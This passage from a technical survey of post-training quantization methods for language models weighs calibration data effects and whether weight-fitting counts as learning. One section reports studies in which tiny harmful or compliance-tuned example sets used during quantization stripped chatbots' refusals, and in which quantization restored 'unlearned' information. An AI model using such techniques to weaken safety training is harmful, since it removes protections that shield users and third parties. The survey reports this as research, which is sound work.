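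PV-Tuning (Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to full QAT. It is designed for formats like AQLM, in which a group of weights shares an entry from a learned list of values. PV-Tuning alternates between adjusting the values in the list by gradient descent and changing which entries the weights use. Because a tiny change to a weight would usually leave it with the same entry, PV-Tuning makes larger changes to a small share of the weights at a time. It backpropagates through the whole model, training it to match the original model's output probabilities. The training text comes from a public sample of about a billion tokens, thousands of times more than GPTQ uses. Malinovskii and colleagues call this process fine-tuning.

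### GuidedQuant and G²PTQ

Other methods use gradients to work out which errors matter, then choose the weights with GPTQ's formulas. GuidedQuant does this with a backward pass through the whole model, before it quantizes anything. GPTQ treats an error of a given size as equally bad wherever it occurs in the calibration text. GuidedQuant replaces GPTQ's Hessian, 2XXᵀ, with

H = (1/n) X diag(g₁², …, g_n²) Xᵀ

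where n is the number of tokens and g₁ to g_n show how strongly each token's loss responds to one of the layer's outputs. If that gradient is 0.1 for one token and 2 for another, an equal error counts 400 times as much on the second. To save memory, GuidedQuant averages these tables over groups of outputs.

The loss may depend on the true next word, so an external target can influence the result, but only by changing how much each error counts. GuidedQuant still minimises the difference from the original layer's outputs, and it would leave the weights unchanged if they did not have to be rounded to a grid.

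G²PTQ, from September 2026, runs new backward passes through each Transformer block alone before quantizing it, instead of a backward pass through the whole model. Liu and colleagues object that GuidedQuant's gradients go out of date because they are computed on the original model, while the later layers receive inputs from a partly quantized one.

G²PTQ also uses a gradient to move the weights. GPTQ's formula assumes that the gradient of the error is zero, which stops being true once earlier blocks have changed the inputs. G²PTQ adds a correction of limited size in the direction that reduces the error. Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method by adding them to GPTQ one by one, using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights quantized to 3 bits.

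| Method | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.28 | 49.28 |
| GPTQ | 55.60 | 33.09 |
| + match the whole block's output | 18.73 | 37.40 |
| + update the estimates during quantization | 17.27 | 38.61 |
| + gradient correction | 17.48 | 39.15 |
| + match the model's probabilities in the last block | 16.12 | 39.83 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the target the method is meant to match. The gradient correction raised accuracy by half a point and made perplexity slightly worse. Without the limit on its size, the correction ruined the model, raising perplexity above a trillion.

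### How much difference do the gradients make?

Frantar and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-50, a small image model, and found that those with and without gradient descent can reach almost the same accuracy.

| ResNet-50 | Gradient descent? | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 76.13 | 76.13 |
| BRECQ | Yes | 75.88 | 75.32 |
| AdaRound | Yes | 75.84 | 75.14 |
| OBQ | No | 75.72 | 75.24 |
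| GPTQ | No | 75.71 | 74.87 |
| AdaQuant | Yes | 74.68 | 64.98 |

At 4 bits, BRECQ and GPTQ differ by only 0.17 points, although only BRECQ uses gradients. AdaQuant also uses them, but does worse than GPTQ and OBQ, which don't. At 3 bits, OBQ beats AdaRound, another gradient-based method. This makes sense because AdaRound, OBQ and GPTQ are all designed to preserve a layer's outputs, and differ mainly in how they search for the weights. GPTQ took less than a minute, while the slower methods took about an hour. A treaty that defined training as requiring a backward pass would cover AdaRound but exempt OBQ, despite their shared goal.

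The comparison is less informative about large language models at 2 bits, where methods that use gradients clearly outperform GPTQ. But those methods usually match the outputs of a whole block or model instead of one layer. GPTQ can calculate its adjustments directly because a linear layer's squared error has a simple formula. A block contains nonlinear steps, so it has no such formula, and gradients are the practical way to find how a weight affects its output.

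The table below orders the methods roughly by how far they backpropagate gradients and how freely they can change the model. Their training targets don't follow the same order. For example, PV-Tuning trains the whole model to match the original, while SpinQuant trains on the true next word but adjusts only rotations.

| Method | What it adjusts | Backward pass through | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
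| Round-to-nearest | Weights, without data | Nothing | None |
| AWQ | Channel scales and clipping | Nothing | Original layer's outputs |
| GPTQ | Weights | Nothing | Original layer's outputs |
| AdaRound | Rounding up or down | One layer | Original layer's outputs |
| AdaQuant | Weights and step sizes | One layer | Original layer's outputs |
| OmniQuant | Clipping and channel scales | One block | Original block's outputs |
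| AutoRound | Rounding offsets and grid range | One block | Original block's outputs |
| G²PTQ | Weights, mostly by GPTQ's formulas | One block | Original block's outputs; final probabilities for the last block |
| ZeroQuant | Weights | One block | Original block's outputs |
| BRECQ | Rounding up or down | Whole model for the error weights, then one block | Original block's outputs |
| GuidedQuant | Weights, by GPTQ's formulas | Whole model, once | Original layer's outputs, weighted by the final loss |
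| SpinQuant | Rotations | Whole model | True next word |
| EfficientQAT | Weights and step sizes, then step sizes only | One block, then whole model | Original block's outputs, then true next word |
| PV-Tuning | Shared values and which weights use them | Whole model | Original model's probabilities |
| Quantization-aware distillation | All weights | Whole model | Original model's probabilities |
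| QAT on the next word | All weights | Whole model | True next word |

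## What does a quantized model take from its calibration data?

Calibration text mainly determines which inputs a quantized model handles accurately. Calibrating on text that resembles the model's later inputs can recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding, especially at 2 or 3 bits. There is no good evidence that ordinary calibration gives a model abilities the original lacked. Researchers have barely studied whether anyone could extract the calibration text from the quantized weights.

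### Calibrating on the wrong text

Lin and colleagues tested how a quantized model performs when its calibration text differs from the text it is evaluated on. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, calibrating on either medical abstracts from PubMed or emails from the energy company Enron, both drawn from the Pile. They then measured perplexity on held-out samples of both collections.

| Method | Tested on | Calibrated on matching text | Calibrated on the other text |
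|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | PubMed | 32.48 | 34.81 |
| GPTQ | Enron | 45.52 | 50.41 |
| AWQ | PubMed | 32.56 | 33.16 |
| AWQ | Enron | 44.57 | 45.07 |

Calibrating on mismatched text raised GPTQ's perplexity by 2.33 on PubMed and 4.89 on Enron, but raised AWQ's by only 0.60 and 0.50. With matching text, the two methods had almost equal perplexity on PubMed.

GPTQ's adjustments help only if the correlations in the calibration text also hold in later text. In the earlier example with two weights of 0.4, GPTQ stored 0 and 1 when the inputs had a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation in later text is −0.8, those stored weights give an error of 0.904, while plain rounding would have given 0.064. AWQ can't adjust individual weights to fit correlations, so the choice of calibration text can help or harm it less.

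Lin and colleagues also compared the methods on MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. They quantized the coding model CodeLlama-7B to 4 bits. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with ten.

| CodeLlama-7B | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.53 | 49.77 |
| Round-to-nearest | 37.51 | 48.49 |
| GPTQ | 31.97 | 44.75 |
| AWQ | 40.64 | 49.25 |

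On code, GPTQ did worse than using no calibration data. This would happen if GPTQ had fitted correlations in the calibration text that don't hold in code, but the experiment didn't vary that text, so it can't confirm this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPTQ beat plain rounding for all three sizes of Llama 2.

AWQ's score of 40.64, though higher than the original model's, probably doesn't mean that AWQ improved the model's coding. The gain is about one problem in 50, and with ten attempts AWQ scored slightly below the original.

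### Counting samples against weights

Lin and colleagues attribute GPTQ's losses to overfitting. A method can overfit because its calibration sample is too small, and comparing the number of samples with the number of weights shows how serious this problem is.

Each calibration token supplies one equation for fitting a row's weights, as in the earlier estimate for AdaQuant. In ordinary regression with p coefficients and n independent samples, the error on new data from the same source exceeds the best possible error by a fraction of roughly p ÷ n. The table applies this rule to GPTQ's usual sample of 262,144 tokens.

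| Layer | Weights per row | Tokens per weight | p ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, most layers | 4,096 | 64 | 2% |
| OPT-6.7B, widest layers | 16,384 | 16 | 6% |
| OPT-175B, most layers | 12,288 | 21 | 5% |
| OPT-175B, widest layers | 49,152 | 5 | 19% |

These figures are rough. Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than the token count. Damping and the grid have the opposite effect because they limit how closely the weights can fit the sample.

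GPTQ has a target for every output of every layer at each calibration token, whereas next-word training has only one correct answer per token. So although OPT-6.7B has about 25,000 weights for every calibration token, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs gets about a billion targets for its 16.8 million weights.

AWQ's search fits only one exponent per layer, which helps explain why 16 passages were enough for it in the experiments described earlier.

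A small sample can't explain the PubMed–Enron result, though. Adding more medical abstracts would make GPTQ fit medical abstracts better, but it wouldn't provide any information about emails. The problem is distribution shift, a difference between the calibration text and the text the model later processes.

Calibration data can also become outdated. In *Calibration Bets on the Past*, Ye and Wanjiku (2026) quantized models that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. They set the activation ranges using one year's market data and tested the models on the next year's. At 4 bits, narrow ranges usually worked better, but lost part of this advantage when the market fluctuated more than it had in the calibration data.

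### How much does the choice of text matter?

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, ran the largest test of this. They drew ten calibration sets from each of five sources, including web pages, news articles and Wikipedia. They used each set to compress nine models with two quantization methods and two pruning methods, and tested the resulting 1,800 models on 11 tasks.

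They report "substantial variations" in task performance, but the largest came from pruning. After pruning with SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B scored between 52.7% and 61.7% on one test, depending on which of ten random samples from the same web crawl they used for calibration. That test has far fewer questions than the others, so its scores may be less stable. With 4-bit GPTQ, the same model's average score ranged from 63.1% to 63.3% across the five sources, compared with 64.3% before quantization.

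Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in their later self-calibration study. The table shows how much Gemma 2B's average accuracy varied across five kinds of calibration text, from web pages to random tokens. The original model scored 60.7%.

| Method | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 59.3 | 59.8 | 0.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 57.9 | 59.9 | 2.0 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 42.1 | 45.2 | 3.1 |
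| SparseGPT (pruning) | 43.4 | 50.8 | 7.4 |

Both pruning methods delete half the weights, and deleting the wrong weight does much more damage than rounding it to a neighbouring value on a 4-bit grid.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the choice of calibration data at 4 bits. Paglieri and colleagues calibrated six models on the same sentences translated into many languages, then tested them in English. OPT-6.7B got much worse when calibrated on most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, while the newer models hardly changed.

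English calibration text may still not be good enough for other languages. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, tested this by measuring perplexity in ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. For Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, replacing English calibration text with a multilingual mix lowered GPTQ's average perplexity by up to 3.52. With AWQ, average perplexity fell only from 14.88 to 14.64.

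The benefit is harder to see in task scores. With GPTQ, the best multilingual mix raised accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.9% to 50.5%, but each score has an error of about 1.1 points. Calibrating only on Swahili made a clearer difference, lowering accuracy to 44.3%.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are an exception to the trend towards robustness. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) quantized a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model to 3 bits, calibrating it on either Wikipedia text or the model's own solutions to maths problems. The maths text raised average accuracy on five tests from 28.3% to 38.1% with GPTQ, but only from 32.8% to 34.6% with AWQ.

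The likely reason they found is that the same channels had large activations in both kinds of text, although the overall patterns of activation were quite different. AWQ relies mainly on the sizes of the activations, so it got similar information from either text, but GPTQ didn't.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports an even larger effect for Qwen3-4B with 3-bit GPTQ. Switching the calibration data from Wikipedia to the model's own maths reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average chain of thought from 30,000 tokens to 12,000.

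Another approach chooses text by which channels it activates. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels*, argue that random samples miss many of the channels that occasionally produce very large activations. Their program repeatedly picks the passage that activates the most important channels not yet covered. The table compares ways of choosing 128 passages by how well LLaMA-3-8B, quantized with 4-bit AWQ, then scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The unquantized model scored 65.3%.

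| How the passages were chosen | Outlier channels covered | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.8% | 63.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 9.9% | 63.4 |
| Most varied activations | 10.4% | 63.8 |
| Best coverage | 26.9% | 64.6 |

Random selection has the second-best coverage but the worst accuracy, which contradicts Shihab and colleagues' claim that the methods rank the same way on both. Their explanation, that activations exceed the quantized range, also fits AWQ poorly, because AWQ leaves activations at 16 bits. The gain may be real, but coverage probably doesn't fully explain it.

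### Does calibration ever add ability?

Quantized models sometimes score higher than the originals. Frantar and colleagues found that OPT-175B scored 76.80% on LAMBADA after 4-bit GPTQ, up from 75.59%. LAMBADA has about 5,150 passages, so the quantized model got about 62 more right.

Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven if the two models had answered separate sets of passages. But they answered the same passages, which removes much of the random variation between their scores. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 400 had changed, chance would typically produce a net difference of about 20, and a net difference of 62 would be hard to dismiss as noise.

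Even a real gain wouldn't show that the model learned from the calibration text, because small disturbances can move a test score either way. Liu, Sun and colleagues quantized only the cache of QwQ-32B, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and left every weight unchanged. The model's average score rose from 78.02% to 79.58%, a bigger gain than on LAMBADA.

Rounding can also bring back abilities that a developer tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that models can recover up to 83% of "unlearned" sensitive information after quantization. Unlearning often changes weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. The recovered information comes from the model's original training, not from the calibration data.

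In a more direct check, Paglieri and colleagues calibrated 4-bit GPTQ models on the full test sets of two benchmarks, including the answers, and then tested the models on the same questions. The scores weren't significantly better than after calibration on ordinary web text.

Task-specific text helps at lower bit-widths. Jiang and colleagues quantized six models to 2 bits with SignRound V2, a newer version of the method behind AutoRound. When they added 80 documents of benchmark training questions to 128 ordinary calibration documents, average accuracy on ten tests rose by 1.83 points, and every model improved. At 4 bits, the gain was 0.01 points.

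In all these cases, the quantized model remained well below the original:

| Model and method | Generic text (%) | Task text (%) | Original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, SignRound V2, 2 bits | 53.7 | 55.5 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPTQ, 2 bits | 36.7 | 39.0 | 72.2 |
| 1.5B reasoning model, GPTQ, 3 bits | 28.3 | 38.1 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B reasoning model, AWQ, 3 bits | 32.8 | 34.6 | 48.7 |

In the Jiang experiment, accuracy on five of the models rose by 3.86 points on the three tests that the calibration text targeted and by 0.20 points on five unrelated tests. The models may have been learning answers from the text, so the researchers tried marking wrong answers as correct in it. The models kept about 90% of the gain.

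This is strong evidence that the models did not learn the answers. SignRound V2 trains the quantized model to match what the original model computes from each input, and the marked answer is only part of that input. Training on the next word would have pushed the model towards the wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues found that some test questions also appeared in their calibration files, but they didn't measure how much this affected the scores. Some of the gain may therefore apply only to those questions.

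Work on reasoning models supports the same conclusion. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes quantizing Qwen3-4B to three possible values per weight. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning worked better than calibrating on a stronger model's answers to the same kind of problem. If the model were picking up skills from the text, you'd expect the stronger model's answers to be more useful. The model's own text is better for reproducing its behaviour because it produces the kinds of activations that occur when the model is in use.

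None of these studies calibrated on facts that the original model doesn't know and then asked the quantized model about them, which would be a cleaner test.

### Could someone recover the calibration text?

No one seems to have published a test of whether calibration text can be detected in, or recovered from, quantized weights. The nearest work looks for the original training data instead, using membership inference attacks that test whether a model was trained on a particular example. *Bits for Privacy* (2025) applies these attacks to image models quantized with AdaRound, BRECQ and Optimal Brain Compression. The most heavily quantized models, at 2 bits, leaked about a tenth as much as the original models but were also less accurate.

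The quantized weights have more than enough room to store the calibration text. GPTQ's usual sample contains at most about 4 million bits of information, while a single layer with 16.8 million weights stores 67 million bits at 4 bits per weight. But GPTQ uses the text only through sums over all the tokens, and many different texts could give nearly the same sums.

Detecting a known passage should be easier than recovering an unknown one. Someone with the original model could run a suspected passage through both the original and the quantized model and measure the layer reconstruction error. If GPTQ had used that passage, the error should be slightly lower than on similar passages it hadn't used. Based on the counts above, the difference is probably a few percent in most layers, which might be enough to detect over a long text. With AWQ, the difference would probably be much smaller.

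### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and quantization can make them refuse more or less often. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that after AWQ, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded on one benchmark fell by 0.7 points for one model and rose by 1.3 for another.

A small average change can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examines how often small models wrongly refuse 250 safe prompts. The average rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but it rose by 22.4 percentage points for one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 for another. These comparisons show the effect of quantization as a whole, not the separate effect of the calibration text.

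In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did vary the text. They quantized two chatbots with AQLM, including a fine-tuning step, using sets of only ten examples. One set contained harmless conversations, another contained harmful requests with harmful answers, and a third paired harmless-looking instructions with answers meant to make the model more compliant. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after quantization.

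| 4-bit AQLM | Original | Harmless examples | Compliance examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 9.2 | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |

The choice of examples clearly mattered, but these results are better evidence about fine-tuning than about calibration. Harmful examples still raised Llama's rate to 75.3% at 8 bits, where rounding does little damage, so most of the harm came from tuning on the examples. The paper also reports the same Gemma result as 67.3% in its text and 55.4% in its table, so its figures need some caution.

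Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't try harmful calibration text with AWQ, which they wrongly describe as needing no calibration data. A test of GPTQ or AWQ that changed only the calibration text would be more informative. When the quantized model is optimized to match the original, harmful text might help preserve refusals, because the quantized model would have to match the original on requests that the original refuses.

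A developer can also change safety behaviour on purpose during calibration. *Q-realign* (2026) added a safety loss to the usual reconstruction loss and used calibration inputs that were 75% malicious, which reduced harmful outputs. When all the inputs were malicious, the reconstruction loss no longer applied, and the model became even safer but much worse at producing language. Because the safety loss is an external target, this procedure can change the model's behaviour as well as preserve it, even though it runs as part of quantization.

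## Is fitting weights to calibration data a kind of learning?

Fitting weights to a sample of data, as GPTQ does, is learning by the textbook statistical definition. But GPTQ can only learn how to round one particular model with little damage. Whether a developer has compressed a model or taught it something depends more on the target of the fit than on the fitting method.

### The case for calling it learning

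Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, define learning as inferring general rules from examples. The usual setup has a sample of inputs x with correct outputs y, a set of functions f to choose from, and a loss that measures how wrong a function is on one example. The average loss over the sample is the empirical risk:

empirical risk = (1/n) × sum of loss(y, f(x)) over the n examples

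GPTQ fits this setup closely. The inputs are the activations that enter a layer, and the correct outputs are what the original layer computes from them. The functions are the versions of the layer whose weights lie on the grid. The loss is the squared error, a standard choice for regression. The empirical risk is the layer reconstruction error divided by the number of tokens.

Statistical learning theory does not require a learner to use gradients, and GPTQ does not use them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defines the theory's basic method, empirical risk minimization, as returning a function with the least error on the sample, however it is found. *Logic of Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a "learner" in this theory is any mapping from a finite training set to a function, even one that no algorithm could compute. GPTQ finds only an approximate minimum, but so does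 gradient descent on a neural network.

GPTQ can also overfit, which a method that uses no data can't do. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a function generalizes well if its average loss on the sample is close to its average loss on new examples from the same source. By the earlier estimate, GPTQ's error on new text could be 2% to 19% above the best possible, depending on the layer.

Researchers' vocabulary doesn't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues, who proved error limits for GPTQ, say that quantization-aware training (QAT) produces "learned" models and post-training methods produce "constructed" ones. Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025), in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, put "learn" in quotation marks even for QAT. They also use the quoted word for post-training methods such as PV-Tuning, which adjust the weights by gradient descent within tight limits. Both papers use the word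 for methods that rely on gradient descent, and their usage has little to do with what a model gains from the data.

### The case against

In an ordinary regression, people collect data to find coefficients they don't already know. A developer who runs GPTQ already has a perfect solution in the original weights, which give zero reconstruction error on any text because WX − WX = 0. Tseng and colleagues note that the KL divergence between the original and quantized models' predictions is also at its minimum when the weights are the original ones. The quantization grid excludes those weights, so the calibration data can only affect which errors the quantized model makes.

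This limits what more data can do. An ordinary regression can start with useless coefficients and end up predicting very well once it has enough examples. Even with unlimited calibration text, GPTQ would at best come as close to the original model as the quantization grid allows. A rounding error can still raise a test score by luck, but the objective does not favour such errors.

The lack of labels is a weaker argument against calling this learning. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf count clustering as learning, for example when an online shop groups its customers by what they buy without deciding on the groups in advance. GPTQ also has a target for every output. These targets come from the original layer rather than from the answers written in the calibration text, which is why Jiang and colleagues could mark wrong answers as correct and keep most of the gain.

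Ordinary compression adapts to its data too. An audio or image codec (a program that encodes and decodes a signal) stores each number as the nearest of a few code values, and the designer can choose those values to suit the signal. Lloyd's algorithm, from the 1950s, is a standard way to do this:

1. Assign each number in the sample to its nearest code value.
2. Move each code value to the average of the numbers assigned to it.
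3. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the sample is 1, 2, 3, 10 and 12 and the code values start at 3 and 10, they settle at 2 and 11. Few people would say this trains the codec, but the same procedure, called k-means, is also a standard clustering method, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf count clustering as learning. The example shows that a procedure can be both compression and learning, so it gives little support to either side.

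### Mitchell's definition and the choice of baseline

In one of the most widely quoted definitions of machine learning, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell says that a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a lesson from Imperial College London, gives the full wording.

To say that something improved, you need a starting point, and quantization offers two. Suppose the task is predicting Wikipedia text, the measure is perplexity and the experience is GPTQ's 128 calibration passages. For OPT-175B at 3 bits, the answer depends entirely on the baseline:

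| Baseline | Perplexity before | Perplexity after GPTQ | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly rounded model | about 7,300 | 8.68 | Yes |
| Original model | 8.34 | 8.68 | No |

The rounded baseline has the advantage of isolating what the calibration data contributed, so an experimenter testing whether calibration helps would choose it.

Improvement over the rounded model is a bad measure of what a model has learned. GPTQ starts from the original weights, not the rounded ones, and the original weights already had the ability it preserves. The measure also makes learning look greatest where rounding does the most damage, so GPTQ's 3-bit model appears to have learned far more than its 4-bit model, even though the 3-bit model is worse.

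The two answers are compatible if they are about different programs. GPTQ learns by Mitchell's definition, because it performs its task, rounding models, better with calibration text than without. The language model's task is to predict text, which it does slightly worse after quantization. Concerns about what AI systems can do are about the language model, so the right baseline for them is the original model.

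### What if compression and learning are the same thing?

Some statisticians see no need to choose between compression and learning. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* treats learning as finding regularities in data, and any regularity can be used to describe the data more briefly. For example, a short program that prints "0001" 2,500 times can describe a 10,000-bit string. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because it contains no regularities to learn.

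The simplest version of the principle picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. For a language model, H is the weight file. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, so a better model gives a shorter description of the text.

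Quantization makes L(H) smaller and usually makes L(D|H) a little larger. The table gives both terms for OPT-175B on a trillion tokens of text, assuming the same perplexity as on WikiText2. It omits the few extra bits needed to store the scales.

| OPT-175B | Weights (trillion bits) | Text (trillion bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 2.80 | 3.06 | 5.86 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | 0.70 | 3.40 | 4.10 |
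| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.70 | 3.07 | 3.77 |

By this standard, both 4-bit models are better than the original. This can happen because storing weights too precisely wastes bits. Grünwald gives the example of a simple statistical model fitted to n observations. Storing each parameter to a precision of about 1/n takes log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million observations. A precision of about 1/√n takes half as many bits and gives a shorter total description.

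The same trade-off appears in learning theory for language models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, prove a limit on how much worse a quantized model can do on new text than the original did on its training text. Usually the largest term in it is roughly

(weights ÷ training tokens) × bits per weight × ln 2 × ln(vocabulary size)

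For a model with 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, this term is 6.0 at 16 bits and 1.1 at 3 bits, in the same units as the next-word loss. In their example, rounding to 3 bits adds about 0.1 to the loss, so fewer bits give a much stronger guarantee.

In both calculations, however, the data is the text that the model was trained on. The calibration text is far too small to be that data. GPTQ's usual sample takes at most about 4 million bits to write down, so using 700 billion bits of weights to describe it would make no sense. Calibration affects the totals only by reducing the damage from rounding.

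Under the description-length view, calling GPTQ compression therefore doesn't rule out that it is also learning. But the view doesn't help classify the methods, because round-to-nearest also shortens the total description length without using any text.

### GPTQ's solver with an outside target

The definitions so far do not distinguish between two features of GPTQ, its solver (closed-form updates with no backward pass) and its target (the original layer's outputs). Changing one at a time shows which feature makes GPTQ a form of compression.

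Start by keeping the solver and replacing the target. Let Y be any outputs that a developer would like the layer to give. The program first finds the best weights without a grid, by ordinary regression:

W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

The error of any quantized weights Ŵ then splits into two parts:

‖Y − ŴX‖² = ‖Y − W*X‖² + ‖W*X − ŴX‖²

The first part doesn't depend on Ŵ. The second is GPTQ's usual objective with W* in place of the original weights, so GPTQ can then quantize W*. The only extra information the program needs is YXᵀ, the products of the desired outputs and the inputs, which it can sum during forward passes.

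The lattice picture from earlier gives the same result, because Babai's algorithm accepts any target. (Chen and colleagues call even the original layer's output an "external target", a wider use of the term than the one here.)

The earlier example had two weights of 0.4, a grid of whole numbers, and inputs with a correlation of 0.8. The original layer adds its inputs. Suppose the developer wants it to subtract one from the other instead, and supplies outputs that happen to match weights of 2.4 and −1.4. The regression finds those weights. GPTQ rounds the first to 2, moves the second from −1.4 to −1.08 to compensate, and then rounds it to −1.

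| Weights | Error on the new target |
|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 (original) | 1.48 |
| 2 and −1 (new) | 0.064 |

The layer now does something it didn't do before, and nobody ran a backward pass. It would be hard to call this compression.

Closed-form fitting is less useful in a deep network because the training text contains the correct next word but not the correct outputs for the middle layers. The backward pass in gradient descent exists largely to solve this problem. A developer could fit the last layer in closed form, but that would only recombine what the earlier layers already compute. So closed-form updates can teach a model something new, but gradient descent is a much more practical way to teach it a lot.

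### Gradient descent with a fidelity target

DiscQuant, a 2025 method, has the same target but a different solver. It uses gradient descent to make the quantized model's predictions match the original's, and it can only round each weight up or down. Tseng and colleagues compared it with GPTQ and their own method, YAQA, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| 4-bit weights | Uses gradients for | KL divergence from the original | Average accuracy (%) |
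|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0 | 69.8 |
| GPTQ | Nothing | 0.038 | 68.0 |
| DiscQuant | Moving the weights | 0.061 | 67.7 |
| YAQA | Measuring which errors matter | 0.028 | 69.1 |

All three produce a slightly damaged copy of the original. DiscQuant's model learned nothing extra from gradient descent and ended up a bit further from the original than GPTQ's. Without the grid, gradient descent would have left the weights where they were, as it would in quantization-aware distillation.

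YAQA shows that a backward pass doesn't require a correct answer. GuidedQuant's gradients can depend on the true next word, but YAQA draws a word at random from the original model's predictions and runs the backward pass as if that word were correct. Averaged over many draws, this measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

Results from quantization-aware distillation also suggest that the model isn't learning the subject matter of the text. When Xin and colleagues distilled AceReason Nemotron on its own solutions to maths and programming problems, keeping only the correct solutions made little difference. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths contest was 71.9% with all the solutions and 70.5% with only the correct ones, and on AIME 2025 it was 61.3% and 61.6%. If the model had been learning maths from the text, the wrong solutions should have lowered its accuracy.

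### The objection from distillation

Distillation into a fresh model has a fidelity target but is not compression. Suppose a developer trains a new network, starting from random weights, to give the same next-word probabilities as a finished model. The target is the finished model's outputs, and the loss is the same KL divergence that quantization-aware distillation uses. Yet the new network starts with no abilities and can end up with much of the teacher's. Xin and colleagues draw this contrast between traditional distillation, in which a larger teacher transfers knowledge to a smaller student, and their own method, which uses the original model as the teacher to recover its own predictions.

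The zero-error argument explains the difference by where the loss starts. In the earlier example, the original model gave "mat" a probability of 70%, "sofa" 20% and "floor" 10%. An exact copy starts with a KL divergence of 0. Under the same loss formula, a fresh network that gives each word a probability of one third starts at 0.30 and has to close that gap entirely through training.

A method should therefore count as compression only if it aims at fidelity to the model it is modifying; having some other fidelity target is not enough. One way to check is to imagine applying the procedure to the finished model without any rounding. If the procedure could still change what the model computes, it can do more than compress.

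| Procedure | Solver | Target | Could it change the model without rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Closed-form updates | Original layer's outputs | No |
| Qronos | Closed-form updates | Original layer's outputs | No |
| Quantization-aware distillation | Gradient descent | Original model's probabilities | No |
| SpinQuant | Gradient descent | True next word | No |
| GPTQ's solver with an outside target | Closed-form updates | Outputs the developer chooses | Yes |
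| QAT on the next word | Gradient descent | True next word | Yes |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Gradient descent | Another model's probabilities | Yes |
| Distillation into a fresh model | Gradient descent | Teacher's probabilities | Yes |

The words "no rounding anywhere" matter for Qronos because it has no errors to correct unless earlier layers have been rounded. SpinQuant has an external target but still counts as compression, because it can only adjust rotations that cancel out. Whether a method counts as compression therefore depends on what it can adjust as well as on its target.

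Mixed objectives fail the test. Q-realign adds a safety loss, so the original model no longer has the best possible score and the procedure would change it even without rounding. Fine-tuning a copy of a model and then distilling the copy back into the original also fails, because the teacher, though closely related to the original, is a different model.

The hardest cases to classify are at 2 bits and below, where quantization does so much damage that the model arguably relearns its abilities during QAT, much as an untrained student would learn them. The criterion still treats the procedure as compression if the original model is the teacher, because the target contains nothing the original lacked. This is the same choice as using the original as the baseline in Mitchell's definition.

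A fidelity target also doesn't guarantee a faithful model. Google's 4-bit Gemma 3 models had such a target, but when Tseng and colleagues tested the version with 12 billion weights, its KL divergence from the original was 0.089. Their own 4-bit version had a lower divergence, although they estimate that Google used 100 times as much data. Google's model also did slightly better than the original, with an average accuracy of 70.8% against 70.2% and a perplexity of 7.56 against 7.85. The accuracy gain is small enough to be chance, but together with the KL divergence it suggests that the training changed the model more than pure copying would.

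Measuring the KL divergence after quantization would catch some of this drift, but only in the model's outputs on the test text. Two models could give very similar outputs on ordinary text and still differ internally. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly examined what distillation into 4 bits does to a model's internal representations.

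## How would existing definitions of training classify these methods?

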